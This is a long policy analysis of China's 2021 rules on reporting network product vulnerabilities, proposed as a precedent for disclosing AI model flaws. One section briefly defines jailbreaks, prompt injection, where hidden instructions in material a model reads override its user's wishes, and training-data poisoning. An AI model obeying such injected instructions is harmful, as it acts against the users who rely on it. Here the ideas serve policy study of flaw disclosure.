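# China's 2021 network product vulnerability regulations as a precedent for reporting AI model flaws

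## How security flaws are disclosed, and how China's rules developed before 2021

The Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities (the 2021 regulations) are Chinese rules on what companies and researchers must do when they find a security flaw in hardware or software. Three government bodies issued them in July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that supplies a product in China must report a flaw in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days, whether or not a fix exists. The regulations also limit what anyone may publish about a flaw and whom they may tell abroad.

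AI developers and governments now face a similar choice. People keep finding ways to make AI models misbehave, and there is no settled custom for who should be told about such a weakness, or how soon. The 2021 regulations are a useful precedent because they have been in practice for five years and come from computer security, where people have argued about the same question since the 1990s.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

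A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a product do what its owner does not want. For example, a photo viewer might set aside a fixed space for each picture's title without checking whether the title fits. A specially made file can then crash the program or even give a stranger control of the computer. The missing check is the vulnerability, and the file is an exploit. Researchers often write a harmless exploit, called proof-of-concept code, to show that a flaw is real, but attackers can sometimes adapt it. The product's maker fixes the flaw by releasing an update, called a patch, which protects only the users who install it.

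A zero-day is a flaw that the maker has had no days to prepare for. Some writers reserve the word for flaws unknown to the maker, while Benincasa (2024), in *From World Champions to State Assets*, applies it to newly discovered flaws that have no fix. The difference matters for the Chinese rules because a flaw that a company reports to MIIT on the second day is usually still a zero-day in Benincasa's sense. Such flaws lose their value quickly as makers patch their products, so a spy agency that relies on them needs a steady supply of new ones (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023, *Sleight of hand*).

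Once a flaw is public, it normally has a CVE number, which identifies it in a catalogue named Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The number consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2010-3609, a flaw that let attackers disable a component VMware used in its software. Makers, researchers and users can cite the number to be sure they mean the same flaw. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022) compiled security notices from five companies and found that many credited nobody. The dates in the notices might refer to the first private report, to publication or to something else. People disagree about whether the CVE system suits flaws in AI models.

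### Who learns of a flaw, and when

Someone who finds the photo viewer's flaw can publish all the details immediately. Users then know to stop opening strange files and the maker has to hurry to fix it, but attackers also learn of the flaw before a patch exists.

Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the product's maker. The maker confirms the flaw, then writes and tests a patch, and the details are published when the patch is ready or a deadline has passed. Google's researchers give makers 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finders, sets a final limit of 180 days in its public programmes. Where many makers share a flaw, or the finder cannot reach the right one, a coordinator can help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University,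 whose guide, as Scott and colleagues summarise it, places good practice between immediate full disclosure and permanent secrecy.

One principle of this practice is that only those needed to make and distribute the fix should know of a flaw before it is made public, because every further recipient makes a leak more likely. European and other industry associations made this argument to MIIT in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry letter on Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Administrative Regulation* (2019). A government that demands reports before a patch exists breaks this principle, unless it helps with the repair or warns those at risk.

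The finder can also keep the flaw secret or sell it. *Chinese hackers are expected to put their country first*, a comment from MERICS, a German research institute on China, gives the going rate for a reliable remote iPhone exploit as up to $1.5 million. Individual prizes at hacking contests reached about $200,000. Many buyers are governments, and an exploit keeps its value only while the maker doesn't know about the flaw.

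Governments have mixed interests. They write the laws that decide whether a finder risks prosecution, they need patches for their own computers, and many also use flaws to hack. In the United States, officials review the most severe flaws that government agencies find and decide case by case whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for offensive use. The National Security Agency (NSA) has said that it tells the maker about 90% of the time, according to BuzzFeed News. Some of what it kept became public in 2016, when a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools allegedly stolen from the agency. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs a major hacking contest, told Insurance Journal (2025) that American finders have no duty to give their discoveries to the NSA.

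### Flaws in AI models

An AI product combines ordinary software, which has ordinary vulnerabilities, with a trained model, whose behaviour is learned from data rather than coded by a programmer. Weaknesses in that behaviour are model-level flaws.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Training data is poisoned when someone plants material in it so that a model trained on it learns a harmful behavior. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer can release a better version but cannot recall or repair the copies that others hold.

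Many of these flaws can't be fixed by adding a missing check, as the photo viewer's flaw can. A developer can retrain the model or filter its inputs and outputs, but this usually makes attacks harder, not impossible.

### The 2017 Cybersecurity Law

China's first general duty to report flaws came with the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 June 2017. Article 22, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), requires providers of network products and services that discover a vulnerability to act on it immediately, to inform users promptly and to "report to the competent departments". It sets no deadline and names no department. Article 26 obliges anyone who publishes information about vulnerabilities to follow "relevant national provisions", most of which the government had yet to write. Article 27 forbids people to supply tools made for breaking into networks. (China amended the law in 2025,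 and the article numbers have since shifted.)

Article 30 allows the departments that protect cybersecurity to use the information they obtain only for that purpose. On paper, this bars them from using a reported flaw to carry out attacks. But the article does not name the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence service, and Article 28 requires network operators to give technical support to the police and the state security organs.

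Detailed guidance on handling flaws existed only as voluntary national standards, according to a 2019 analysis on Conventus Law, a legal news site. Researchers could also send their findings to two state databases. The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, runs the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD), and a bureau of the MSS runs the CNNVD. Article 22 did require reporting, but it set no deadline and didn't specify who should receive the reports, so it probably brought in few. Cary and Del Rosso therefore overstate slightly when they conclude that before 2021 the government could only receive what people volunteered.

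### The end of the trips abroad

Many of the flaws Chinese researchers found were going to foreign companies. At Pwn2Own, an annual contest in Vancouver, teams break into fully updated products for prize money, and the organisers pass the flaws to the makers. One Chinese team won 13% of the prize money in 2014. By Benincasa's count, teams from the security company Qihoo 360 and the internet group Tencent were winning nearly 80% by 2017. The South China Morning Post reported that the top five finishers that year were all Chinese.

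No Chinese team took part in the contest in March 2018. Beijing Chaitin Technology, a security firm that had done well the year before, told the South China Morning Post that the government had instructed it in late 2017 to stay away from such contests (*China discourages its hackers from foreign competitions so they don't help others*). The contest's organisers cited "regulatory changes in some countries" and later confirmed they meant China. Later accounts describe a ban, which Cary and Del Rosso attribute to the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police. Reports from the time rely on statements from Chaitin, the organisers and foreign experts, and cite no published order.

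Under the restriction, researchers could not attend conferences or tell third parties about flaws, but they could still report or sell them to the makers, according to Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in CyberScoop's *China’s government is keeping its security researchers from attending conferences*. Many continued to do so. Benincasa found that between 2017 and 2023, Chinese researchers supplied 27% of the vulnerabilities that outsiders reported to the reward programmes of Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android.

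A written rule followed in June 2018, when the MPS and the office of the Communist Party's cyberspace commission signed a notice on hacking contests. They published it that September. Under the notice, people at a contest who find flaws that could endanger national security or the public interest must promptly report them to the police and other departments, and must also notify the product's maker. They may not pass on technical details without authorisation. At contests abroad, they may not give such flaws to foreign organisations or individuals.

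Summaries often make this notice stricter than it is. Insurance Journal describes a duty to report flaws found in contests to the government first, but the notice does not specify whether the police or the product's maker must be told first, and it covers only flaws that involve national security or the public interest. The introduction to *Notice on Regulating the Promotion of Cybersecurity Competitions*, the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, refers to police "approval" for people on major state or military projects who want to compete abroad. The translated clause requires them only to "report" to the police, and Creemers and Triolo (2018) also translate it as a report for filing in *New Red Tape for Chinese Cybersecurity Competitors (Translation)*. Having to inform the police may well still deter researchers from going.

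In November 2018 China opened a contest of its own in Chengdu, the Tianfu Cup, where teams attacked many of the same Western products.

### Flaws as a national resource

Zhou Hongyi, the head of the security company Qihoo 360 and a member of a political advisory body to the government, gave the clearest statement of the thinking behind these steps in 2017. He criticised Chinese researchers who took their discoveries to contests abroad, arguing that vulnerabilities were "important strategic resources" and should stay in China. Wei Xingguo, the chief technology officer of another security company, MoreSec, was blunter in the South China Morning Post: "If cybersecurity is a battlefield, then loopholes are munitions."

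Neither of them was making government policy, and the official texts refer to preventing risk, but the state's actions fit the idea. Besides keeping researchers at home, it backed a series of contests for software that finds, exploits and patches flaws automatically. CSET's *Robot Hacking Games* counts at least seven since 2017, and the military came to run some of them. Chaitin said it would prioritize sending flaws to the MSS database. MERICS concluded at the time that Beijing had come to treat hackers as a strategic reserve, and warned that an obligation to report flaws to the state might come next.

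### The 2019 draft and the final text

On 18 June 2019 MIIT published draft Provisions for Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Management and asked for comments within a month. The draft already contained much of what foreign critics later objected to. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), Article 6 bars outside researchers from releasing any information about a flaw before the maker issues a patch or other protective measure. They also may not deliberately exaggerate the danger, or publish tools made for exploiting flaws where this would harm cybersecurity. Article 5 has MIIT, the MPS and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, share information on vulnerabilities in real time. Article 10 encourages finders to report flaws to CNVD and CNNVD.

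The draft would also have given makers 90 days to fix a product and providers 10 days to fix an online service or system. The industry associations objected that some repairs, especially to hardware, involve several companies and long testing, and that fixed deadlines would push makers to repair flaws in order of arrival rather than severity. They also wanted researchers to remain free to publish when a maker fails to act in reasonable time, since the threat of publication prompts some makers to act.

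The associations did not complain about early reports to MIIT, perhaps because the draft may not have required them. When users or technical partners had to act, the provider was to warn them and report the flaw to MIIT, both "within 5 days". The translation does not make clear when the five days begin, but the analysis on Conventus Law counts them from when the provider has taken its measures. If that is right, MIIT would have heard of a flaw in a product only after the fix, perhaps three months after its discovery, and the draft contained no duty to report unpatched flaws.

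In November 2019 the CAC proposed its own rules on publishing information about cyber threats. They would have banned details that let a reader repeat an attack in full, and required people to notify the authorities before publishing certain reports, as New America's *Translation* (2019) shows.

MIIT, the CAC and the MPS jointly issued the final text on 12 July 2021. It drops the draft's 90-day and 10-day limits and requires makers only to repair flaws "in a timely manner", much as the industry had asked. The reporting deadline became stricter. It is now two days and runs from the flaw's discovery, not its repair. The reporting duty applies to providers of network products, whereas the draft had also named service providers and network operators. Researchers still may not publish before a fix, but the final text adds an exception for urgent cases, which must go through the maker, MIIT and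 the MPS.

The final text also bars anyone from telling an organisation or individual abroad about an undisclosed flaw, unless they are the product's maker. The 2019 draft lacked this restriction. Segal had described almost the same restriction in March 2018, when it applied to people who wanted to travel to contests. Since September 2021 it has applied to everyone in China who looks for flaws.

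## What the 2021 regulations require

The 2021 regulations consist of 16 short articles. Scott and colleagues reprint them all in a machine translation that garbles a few clauses. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) sets out the duties in a table for clients of Han Kun, a Chinese law firm. The same two lawyers' Chinese-language review, *《网络产品安全漏洞管理规定》简评* (段 and 解, 2021), stays close to the official wording and helps settle several points that English summaries get wrong. The regulations are still in force, according to *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's online policy tracker.

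### Who must comply

Article 2 applies the regulations to providers of network products in China, to network operators there, and to any organisation or person who finds, collects or publishes flaws.

The regulations define a provider only as one that supplies hardware or software. Scott and colleagues point out that this leaves several cases unclear, such as a multinational company with an office in China, or a researcher whom a provider funds but does not employ. Open-source software is also difficult to classify, since its developers often give it away and may have no company behind them.

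Network operators are a much larger group. The Cybersecurity Law defines them as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides a network service. Most companies run their computers on a network, so most are operators, as the law firm Garrigues points out in *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products*. A company can also have several roles at once. A phone maker provides phones, operates an office network and may employ people who look for flaws in other companies' software. Its duties depend on where the flaw is.

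Article 7 requires the phone maker to verify, report and fix flaws in its own phones. Article 8 requires it to verify flaws in its office network immediately and repair them promptly, but does not require it to tell the government. The Cybersecurity Law does require operators to report incidents that endanger cybersecurity, according to CSET's translation of the amended law, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). An incident here is something like a break-in, so a flaw that nobody has exploited would not normally count. If the company's researchers find a flaw in someone else's product, Article 9 limits what they may publish, and Article 11 requires the company to guard against leaks.

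Under Article 4, nobody may use flaws to endanger cybersecurity, knowingly help others do so, or illegally collect, sell or publish information about flaws. The Record's July 2021 news article *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* omits "illegally" from its summary, so it appears to describe a ban on all collection and publication. The Chinese text includes the word (非法), and a total ban would contradict Article 9, which sets conditions for publishing. But the regulations do not explain which sales are illegal, so a researcher cannot tell from the text whether selling a flaw to a buyer inside China is allowed.

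Article 5 requires providers, operators and platforms that collect flaw reports to keep a channel open for receiving them and to store the logs for at least six months. Garrigues describes this duty as applying to everyone who looks for flaws, but the article does not impose it on lone researchers, as HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* also shows.

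Article 3 makes the CAC responsible for coordinating the government's work on vulnerabilities. MIIT manages vulnerabilities generally and supervises the telecommunications and internet industries. The MPS also has a supervisory role and pursues people who use vulnerabilities to commit crimes. The departments must share vulnerability information in real time and assess major risks together. The article does not mention the MSS.

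### What a provider must do

Suppose the maker of the photo viewer described earlier learns that a specially made file can crash its program. Article 7 requires the maker to immediately verify the flaw and assess how much harm it could do and how widely. If the flaw is in a component from another company, such as a library that decodes image files, the maker must also notify that supplier immediately.

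The maker must report the flaw within two days to the NVDB, MIIT's platform for sharing threats and vulnerabilities. It must also organise a repair, but there is no fixed deadline for this. If users have to install an update, the maker must promptly warn those who may be affected, explain the remedy and give them technical support. These users include other manufacturers that build the product into their own. Article 7 also encourages makers to reward people who report flaws, but does not require it.

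The clause that sets the two-day limit does not specify when it starts. The preceding clause covers what a provider does after discovering or learning of a flaw, and most commentators count the two days from that discovery or notice. Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, ties the provider's duties to "discovering or being informed of" a vulnerability. On this reading, an email from a stranger is enough to start the two-day period, even if nobody at the provider had noticed anything wrong. A provider might argue that it does not know of a flaw until it has verified it, since many such emails are mistaken. The wording does not rule this out but offers little support for it.

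The regulations set the reporting limit in days (2 日), which English accounts often convert to 48 hours. The text makes no exception for weekends. When Cary and Del Rosso looked at the reporting platform in 2023, it was open from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Beijing time, and only to Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number, so a foreign provider would presumably need someone in China to file its reports.

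A report must give the product's name, model and version, and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, potential harm and scope of impact. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, an American think tank, told The Record that the duty to hand over the technical details within two days was "the most troubling part of the law". The regulations do not require an exploit or specify how detailed the technical description should be. For the photo viewer, "the program does not check the length of the title" might be enough, and a skilled attacker could work out an exploit from that sentence.

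The regulations also set no severity threshold. Scott and colleagues note that they provide no system for rating flaws, and doubt that MIIT can cope with the volume of reports the rules appear to demand. Read literally, the rules require a provider to report a trivial bug with a minor security effect as fast as one that lets a stranger take over a computer.

Article 7 requires MIIT's platform to pass the reported information simultaneously to CNCERT/CC and the MPS's National Network and Information Security Information Notification Center, whether or not the provider agrees.

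### What finders may publish

Article 9 governs people and organisations that look for flaws and disclose them publicly online, in the media, at conferences or at contests. Their disclosures must be necessary, truthful and objective, and must help prevent security risks. The article also lists specific limits on disclosure.

Article 9 bars anyone from publishing information about a flaw before the provider has offered a way to repair it. The Record describes this as giving the provider "a reasonable chance to patch", which is how coordinated disclosure usually works. The Chinese rule is stricter because, unlike Google's 90-day policy, it sets no date after which a researcher may publish anyway. A provider that never repairs its product can therefore keep a flaw secret indefinitely, unless the authorities intervene.

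The regulations include an exception for early publication. A finder who thinks the public needs to know sooner must assess this together with the provider and report to MIIT and the MPS. The two ministries then organise an assessment. In Duan and Xie's translation, the ministries publish the information afterwards, so the finder can ask for early publication but does not control it. The article does not cover what happens if the provider refuses to take part.

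When researchers publish a flaw, they must release a repair or protective measure at the same time. For most flaws, this will mean pointing to the maker's update.

A separate rule protects organisations that use a product by barring anyone from publishing details of flaws in networks, systems or equipment that an operator has in use. Garrigues overstates this rule by telling clients that platforms "shall not publish details of the vulnerability" at all. A more natural reading is that a researcher may describe a flaw in a type of router after the fix, but may not reveal that a particular hospital still runs the unrepaired version. But the wording is loose enough to worry a cautious researcher, because any popular router is in use by some operator.

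The article also forbids deliberately exaggerating the danger of a flaw, or using information about it for malicious hype, fraud or extortion. It sets no standard for what counts as exaggeration. Researchers and makers often disagree about how serious a flaw is, so a researcher who calls one critical may have to defend that description to an official.

Article 9 bars people from publishing or supplying programs and tools made specifically for exploiting flaws in order to endanger cybersecurity. This is narrower than the ban on releasing proof-of-concept code that Cary and Del Rosso describe. A harmless demonstration that opens the calculator on the researcher's own machine arguably isn't made to endanger cybersecurity. But the article contains no exemption for research, and the ban still applies after a fix is released, when many researchers elsewhere publish their code so that others can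 test whether the update works.

During major state events, nobody may publish information about flaws without the consent of the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), even if the maker has already fixed them. The regulations do not list these events or limit how long they may last.

### Telling people abroad

Item 7 of Article 9 forbids people to provide undisclosed information about a flaw to overseas organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. The Chinese word for "overseas", 境外, literally means "outside the borders". In the notes to its translation of the Cybersecurity Law, CSET explains that the term covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as foreign countries. If the 2021 regulations use it in the same sense, they bar a researcher in Shenzhen from discussing an unpublished flaw with a colleague at a university in Hong Kong.

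The exception lets Chinese researchers continue reporting flaws to companies such as Apple and Microsoft. Schneier (2021), an American security expert, made this point in the blog post *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* two days after the regulations came out, and concluded that the restriction "just blocks the cyber-arms trade". That is too generous, since the restriction also blocks much sharing unrelated to selling exploits. A researcher cannot show an unpublished flaw to a foreign co-author or ask a foreign specialist whether it is real. The exception also does not cover reports to CERT/CC, the American coordinator, because it does not provide the product.

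The seventh item restricts sharing information about a flaw only when the recipient is outside China. A researcher may still discuss a flaw privately with another company in China, provided that this does not amount to publication or to an "illegal" sale under Article 4. Dark Reading's news report *China's Claim on Vulnerability Details Could Chill Researchers* (2021) overstates the restriction in saying that it became illegal to share such information with anyone except the government and the maker.

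It is unclear which companies the exception lets a researcher tell about a flaw. Chinese has no articles, so 网络产品提供者 could mean "the provider" of the flawed product or "providers" of network products in general. Duan and Xie translate it as "the provider", while the machine translation in Scott and colleagues uses the plural. The difference matters when the flaw is in a component that dozens of foreign companies use. If the exception covers only the provider of the flawed product, a researcher may tell only the component's maker and must rely on it to warn the others. If it covers any provider, the researcher could warn all of them directly.

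The rule's geographic reach is also unclear. In Article 2, "within the territory" describes providers and operators, but does not clearly apply to people who look for flaws. The experts Dark Reading consulted expected that even Chinese citizens living overseas might hold back from research.

### Platforms that collect reports

Under Article 10, anyone who sets up a platform for collecting information about flaws must register it with MIIT. The ministry informs the MPS and the CAC and publishes a list of registered platforms. The Record takes this to mean that every maker and operator must register its own reporting channel. However, Article 5 lists providers, operators and collection platforms separately, which suggests that an ordinary company's inbox for reports about its own products is not a platform.

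Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties, told The Record that Western platforms that run bounty programs for many companies might have to give MIIT every report within two days, including reports about non-Chinese companies, to keep receiving reports from Chinese researchers legally. She called this "a backdoor straight to the Chinese government". The regulations do not go that far, because the two-day duty in Article 7 falls on providers, while a platform as such has to register, keep logs and prevent leaks. It is harder to say whether a Chinese researcher may use a foreign platform at all, since the platform isn't the product's provider, though it might argue that it receives the report on the provider's behalf.

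### Must every researcher report within 48 hours?

Many English-language accounts describe a duty on everyone who finds a flaw to report it to the government. A podcast description from Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, refers to rules that "require researchers to inform the government of all flaws in code within 48 hours". Schneier's post states that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter by a commission that advises the US Congress on China, includes researchers as well as companies among those who must submit every flaw they discover.

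The regulations require network product providers, but not others who find flaws, to report them. Article 7 opens with the words "network product providers", and all its duties, including the two-day report, apply to them. Article 6 only encourages other organisations and individuals to notify the provider. Article 10 encourages people who find flaws to report them to any of four state databases: the NVDB, the MPS centre's platform, CNCERT/CC's CNVD and the CNNVD. 段 and 解 list these reports under 鼓励事项, "encouraged matters", in a separate column from legal obligations. Other rules can still compel a finder to report, as the 2018 notice on hacking contests does for flaws that could endanger national security.

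Cary and Del Rosso describe how the rules bring researchers' findings into MIIT's system without ordering the researchers to report them. A researcher who wants to publish has to wait for a repair, and the provider can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about. So in practice the researcher often tells the provider, and the provider tells MIIT within two days.

A researcher who finds a flaw and tells nobody does not break Article 7. If the flaw is in a foreign product that nobody supplies in China, the researcher can report it to the maker, who has no evident duty to pass it on.

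Cary and Del Rosso also read the duty on companies broadly, writing that companies doing business in China must report flaws "in their products or products they use". This is right for components. A car maker that builds another firm's software into its cars must report a flaw in that software, because it is also a flaw in the cars. But if the car maker's accountants find a flaw in their spreadsheet program, the company is only an operator, and Article 8 does not require it to report the flaw.

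Cary and Del Rosso write in a footnote that "it seems" researchers who find flaws in other companies' code "are also required" to share them with MIIT. Their evidence is a news report on what happened to Alibaba Cloud in December 2021.

### Log4Shell and Alibaba Cloud

Log4j is a free software library that many programs use to record their activity. The Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, maintains it. In late 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a researcher on Alibaba Cloud's security team, found a severe flaw in it, which became known as Log4Shell. Attackers could easily exploit it, for instance by typing a message into the chat of a Minecraft server. By some estimates a tenth of all digital systems were vulnerable.

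In Scott and colleagues' timeline, Chen privately emailed Apache about the flaw on 24 November 2021. By 9 December he had written again to warn that people were discussing it on security forums, and makers around the world were soon racing to patch their products. On 22 December news media reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership that shares information about cyber threats. In a statement, the company linked the suspension to its failure to tell MIIT about the flaw promptly.

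Whether Alibaba Cloud broke the 2021 regulations depends on its role. It did not make Log4j. If it was only the finder of the flaw, it was free to tell Apache, as Article 6 encourages, and had no duty to tell MIIT. Apache is overseas, but the exception for providers should cover it if an organisation that gives software away counts as a provider. However, Alibaba Cloud also sells software and computing services, and some of its products very probably contained Log4j. If so, it was also a provider of products with a flawed component, and had to notify Apache immediately, which it did, and report to the NVDB by about 26 November.

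MIIT may not have relied on the regulations when it suspended Alibaba Cloud from the partnership. An anonymous source familiar with the matter told Scott and colleagues that the ministry had more likely acted under a clause in Alibaba Cloud's contract for the information-sharing platform, and the Wall Street Journal reported the same. Other outlets, such as Infosecurity Magazine, described the suspension as enforcement of the regulations. The sanction fits the contract better, because the law lists an order to correct the failure, a warning and fines for a provider that fails to report, and does not mention suspension from a partnership.

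Alibaba had other troubles with the government, which had fined it $2.8 billion in an antitrust case that April. A company in better standing might have received a quiet reprimand.

The case is therefore weak evidence that all researchers have a legal duty to report. But it does show that a large company can suffer for telling a product's maker about a flaw and not telling MIIT soon enough, even when the legal duty is doubtful, which gave other companies reason to take note. When Scott and colleagues published their study in September 2022, they knew of no other documented instance of possible enforcement.

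### Penalties

The 2021 regulations rely on the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law instead of setting their own fines. Articles 12 to 15 cite those penalties by the article numbers used before the law was amended in October 2025. Article 13, for instance, refers to Article 59 of the law for the penalties on operators. Those penalties are now in Article 61, and Article 59 covers public emergencies.

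The table's 2021 amounts come from Duan and Xie, and the current ones from CSET's translation. Except for attacks, the ranges apply mainly when the offender refuses to correct the problem or when harm results. Otherwise the offender usually receives an order and a warning, though operators and people who break the publication rules can now receive a smaller fine immediately.

| Breach | Fine in 2021 (RMB) | Fine under the amended law (RMB) |
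|---|---|---|
| A provider fails to fix or report a flaw | 50,000 to 500,000 | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| An ordinary network operator fails to fix a flaw | 10,000 to 100,000 | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Someone breaks the rules on publishing flaws | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| An individual uses a flaw to endanger cybersecurity, or helps others to | 50,000 to 1 million, and up to 15 days' detention | 50,000 to 1 million, and up to 15 days' detention |

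The most important change is a new top tier of fines for everything in the table except attacks. If a violation has severe consequences, such as a large-scale data leak, the fine is between 500,000 and 2 million yuan. If the consequences are exceptionally severe, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions, the fine can reach 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. Individual managers can then be fined up to 1 million yuan.

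Even the maximum fine is small for a large technology company, but the penalties are a greater threat to researchers and small security firms. The ordinary maximum fine for breaking the publication rules has risen tenfold, and the authorities can also suspend a firm's business, close its website or revoke its licence. Anyone the police punish for attacks is barred from cybersecurity management and key network positions for five years, or permanently if the penalty is criminal.

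It is unclear which penalty applies to someone who breaks the ban on telling people abroad about flaws. Duan and Xie list the ban among the duties of people who look for flaws, with the same fines as for unlawful publication. But those fines are based on a provision of the Cybersecurity Law about releasing information "to the public", which hardly describes a private email to one foreign colleague.

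### An ordinary flaw from discovery to publication

Suppose an independent researcher in Hangzhou finds the photo viewer's flaw on Monday 1 June 2026. A company in Shenzhen makes the viewer, using an image library it bought from another Chinese company. The viewer's maker reports the flaw to MIIT on the last permitted day and needs until 20 July to prepare an update, so MIIT knows about the flaw for 45 days before users do.

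| Date | What happens | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The researcher finds the flaw and has no duty to report it. Publishing it is forbidden, and so is giving details to anyone overseas other than the product's provider. | 6, 9, 10 |
| 3 June | The researcher emails the maker, whose two days now begin. The maker logs the email, verifies the flaw, traces it to the image library and immediately notifies the library's supplier. The supplier now has two days to file a report of its own. | 5, 6, 7 |
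| 5 June | The maker reports to the NVDB, which passes the information to CNCERT/CC and the MPS centre. | 7 |
| 6 June to 19 July | The supplier repairs the library, and the maker builds and tests an update. No fixed deadline applies, and the researcher still has to keep quiet. | 7, 9 |
| 20 July | The maker releases the update and tells users how to install it. The researcher may now publish an account of the flaw that points to the update, but may not include an attack tool. If a major national event is under way, the researcher needs the consent of the MPS. | 7, 9 |
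| 21 July | The flaw is public, so the ban on sharing undisclosed details overseas no longer applies to what the researcher has published. | 9 |

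## Where the reports go and whether they are used for hacking

The NVDB passes each report to CNCERT/CC and the police, as Article 7 requires, but the regulations do not cover what happens to it afterwards. In 2023, Cary and Del Rosso reconstructed the later steps from the databases' charters, membership lists and procurement records. They found that CNCERT/CC shares vulnerability data with organisations including an office of the MSS. There is fairly good evidence that the MSS can see the reports, but the evidence that Chinese hackers use them is mostly circumstantial.

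### The path of a report

MIIT's Cybersecurity Management Bureau runs the NVDB, which has a central platform and five databases. The databases cover general network products, industrial control systems (the computers that run factories and power plants), internet-connected vehicles, mobile apps, and Chinese-made products that the government uses. The NVDB does not publish the flaws it receives.

Cary obtained a copy of its report form and described it in a January 2024 interview with The Record, *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*. The form asks for the product, its manufacturer, whether the flaw is already public and exactly how to trigger it. This goes further than the regulations, which require only a description of the flaw's technical characteristics. The maker of the photo viewer would have to explain what kind of file crashes the program, and could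 also upload the file itself.

It is unclear how many foreign companies file these reports. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of foreign companies on a list of those that submit flaws in their own industrial products, and *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) names Schneider Electric as one that complies. Cary told The Record that he would be astounded if Microsoft took part without some workaround, though he had no inside knowledge of its decisions.

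One copy of each report goes to the MPS, the police ministry. The police hack targets inside China, so Cary and Del Rosso suggest that the ministry could use the flaws for surveillance or criminal investigations, though they do not cite a case of this.

The other copy goes to CNCERT/CC, which runs the CNVD to help defend networks in China and elsewhere. Under its charter, the CNVD distributes vulnerability data to partners called technology collaboration organisations, which are supposed to build the data into the security services they sell. One partner is the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, the same bureau that runs the CNNVD. Another is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. The partners also include a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies both attack and defence. Cary and Del Rosso argue that these organisations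 would be negligent not to pass what they receive to their hackers.

Most of this path is documented. The regulations order MIIT to share its reports with CNCERT/CC, the charter provides for sharing with partners, and the list of partners includes the MSS office. Cary and Del Rosso infer that CNCERT/CC enters MIIT's reports into the CNVD and that the partners can read them while they are still useful for hacking. No public document shows when partners receive reports or how much of each report they see.

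The MSS may also have more direct routes to the reports. Cary and Del Rosso obtained membership lists for four of the NVDB's five databases, and 48 of the 103 companies on them also report flaws to the CNNVD. The China Software Testing Center, one of four organisations that help oversee the NVDB, lists the MSS as a customer. But a guide on the NVDB's website indicates only that some users can read some reports, so membership does not prove that a company can see other companies' flaws.

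### Three databases with similar names

The NVDB, the CNVD and the CNNVD belong to different parts of the government and obtain their flaws in different ways.

| | NVDB | CNVD | CNNVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | MIIT | CNCERT/CC | The 13th Bureau of the MSS |
| Main sources | Providers, which must report by law | Volunteers, three partner databases and, under the regulations, the NVDB | Member companies, which have annual quotas, and volunteers |
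| What it publishes | Nothing | Flaws, apparently only after a patch | Flaws that are already public elsewhere |
| Who else receives the data | CNCERT/CC and the MPS | Security companies, universities and an MSS office | Not public |

The CNVD's partner databases give it access to several groups of researchers. One database collects reports of flaws that students and staff find in products universities use. Another, Vulbox, is a marketplace where companies pay people to find flaws in their products, and it passes the results to the CNVD.

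The CNNVD relies on companies it calls technical support units. There were 15 in 2016 and 151 in 2023. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, including five critical ones. It must also give early warning of at least ten critical flaws that it sees attackers using. The two lower tiers have smaller quotas.

Cary and Del Rosso calculated from these rules that the 151 companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and give the MSS at least 1,955 flaws a year, or about 13 per company. At least 141 of the flaws are critical. Nobody has counted the actual submissions. The real total could be much higher if companies exceed their quotas, or lower if some miss them or several submit the same flaw. The CNNVD's public entries don't help establish the total, because each one cites information that was already public and none credits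 a member company.

Cary and Del Rosso consider it almost certain that the MSS evaluates these flaws for use in hacking. This is a reasonable inference, since an intelligence service runs the database and sets quotas for critical flaws. But this channel is separate from the mandatory one, so the MSS would still receive these flaws if China repealed the 2021 regulations. Companies report flaws to the CNNVD to keep their membership, and Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, an analysis with data from 2025, lists money, certificates, honorary titles and better access to government contracts among the rewards.

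### The fall in published industrial flaws

The CNVD's section for industrial control systems published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Cary told The Record that the numbers collapsed in the summer and autumn of 2021, when the government issued the regulations and they took effect. The CNVD's total output also fell significantly.

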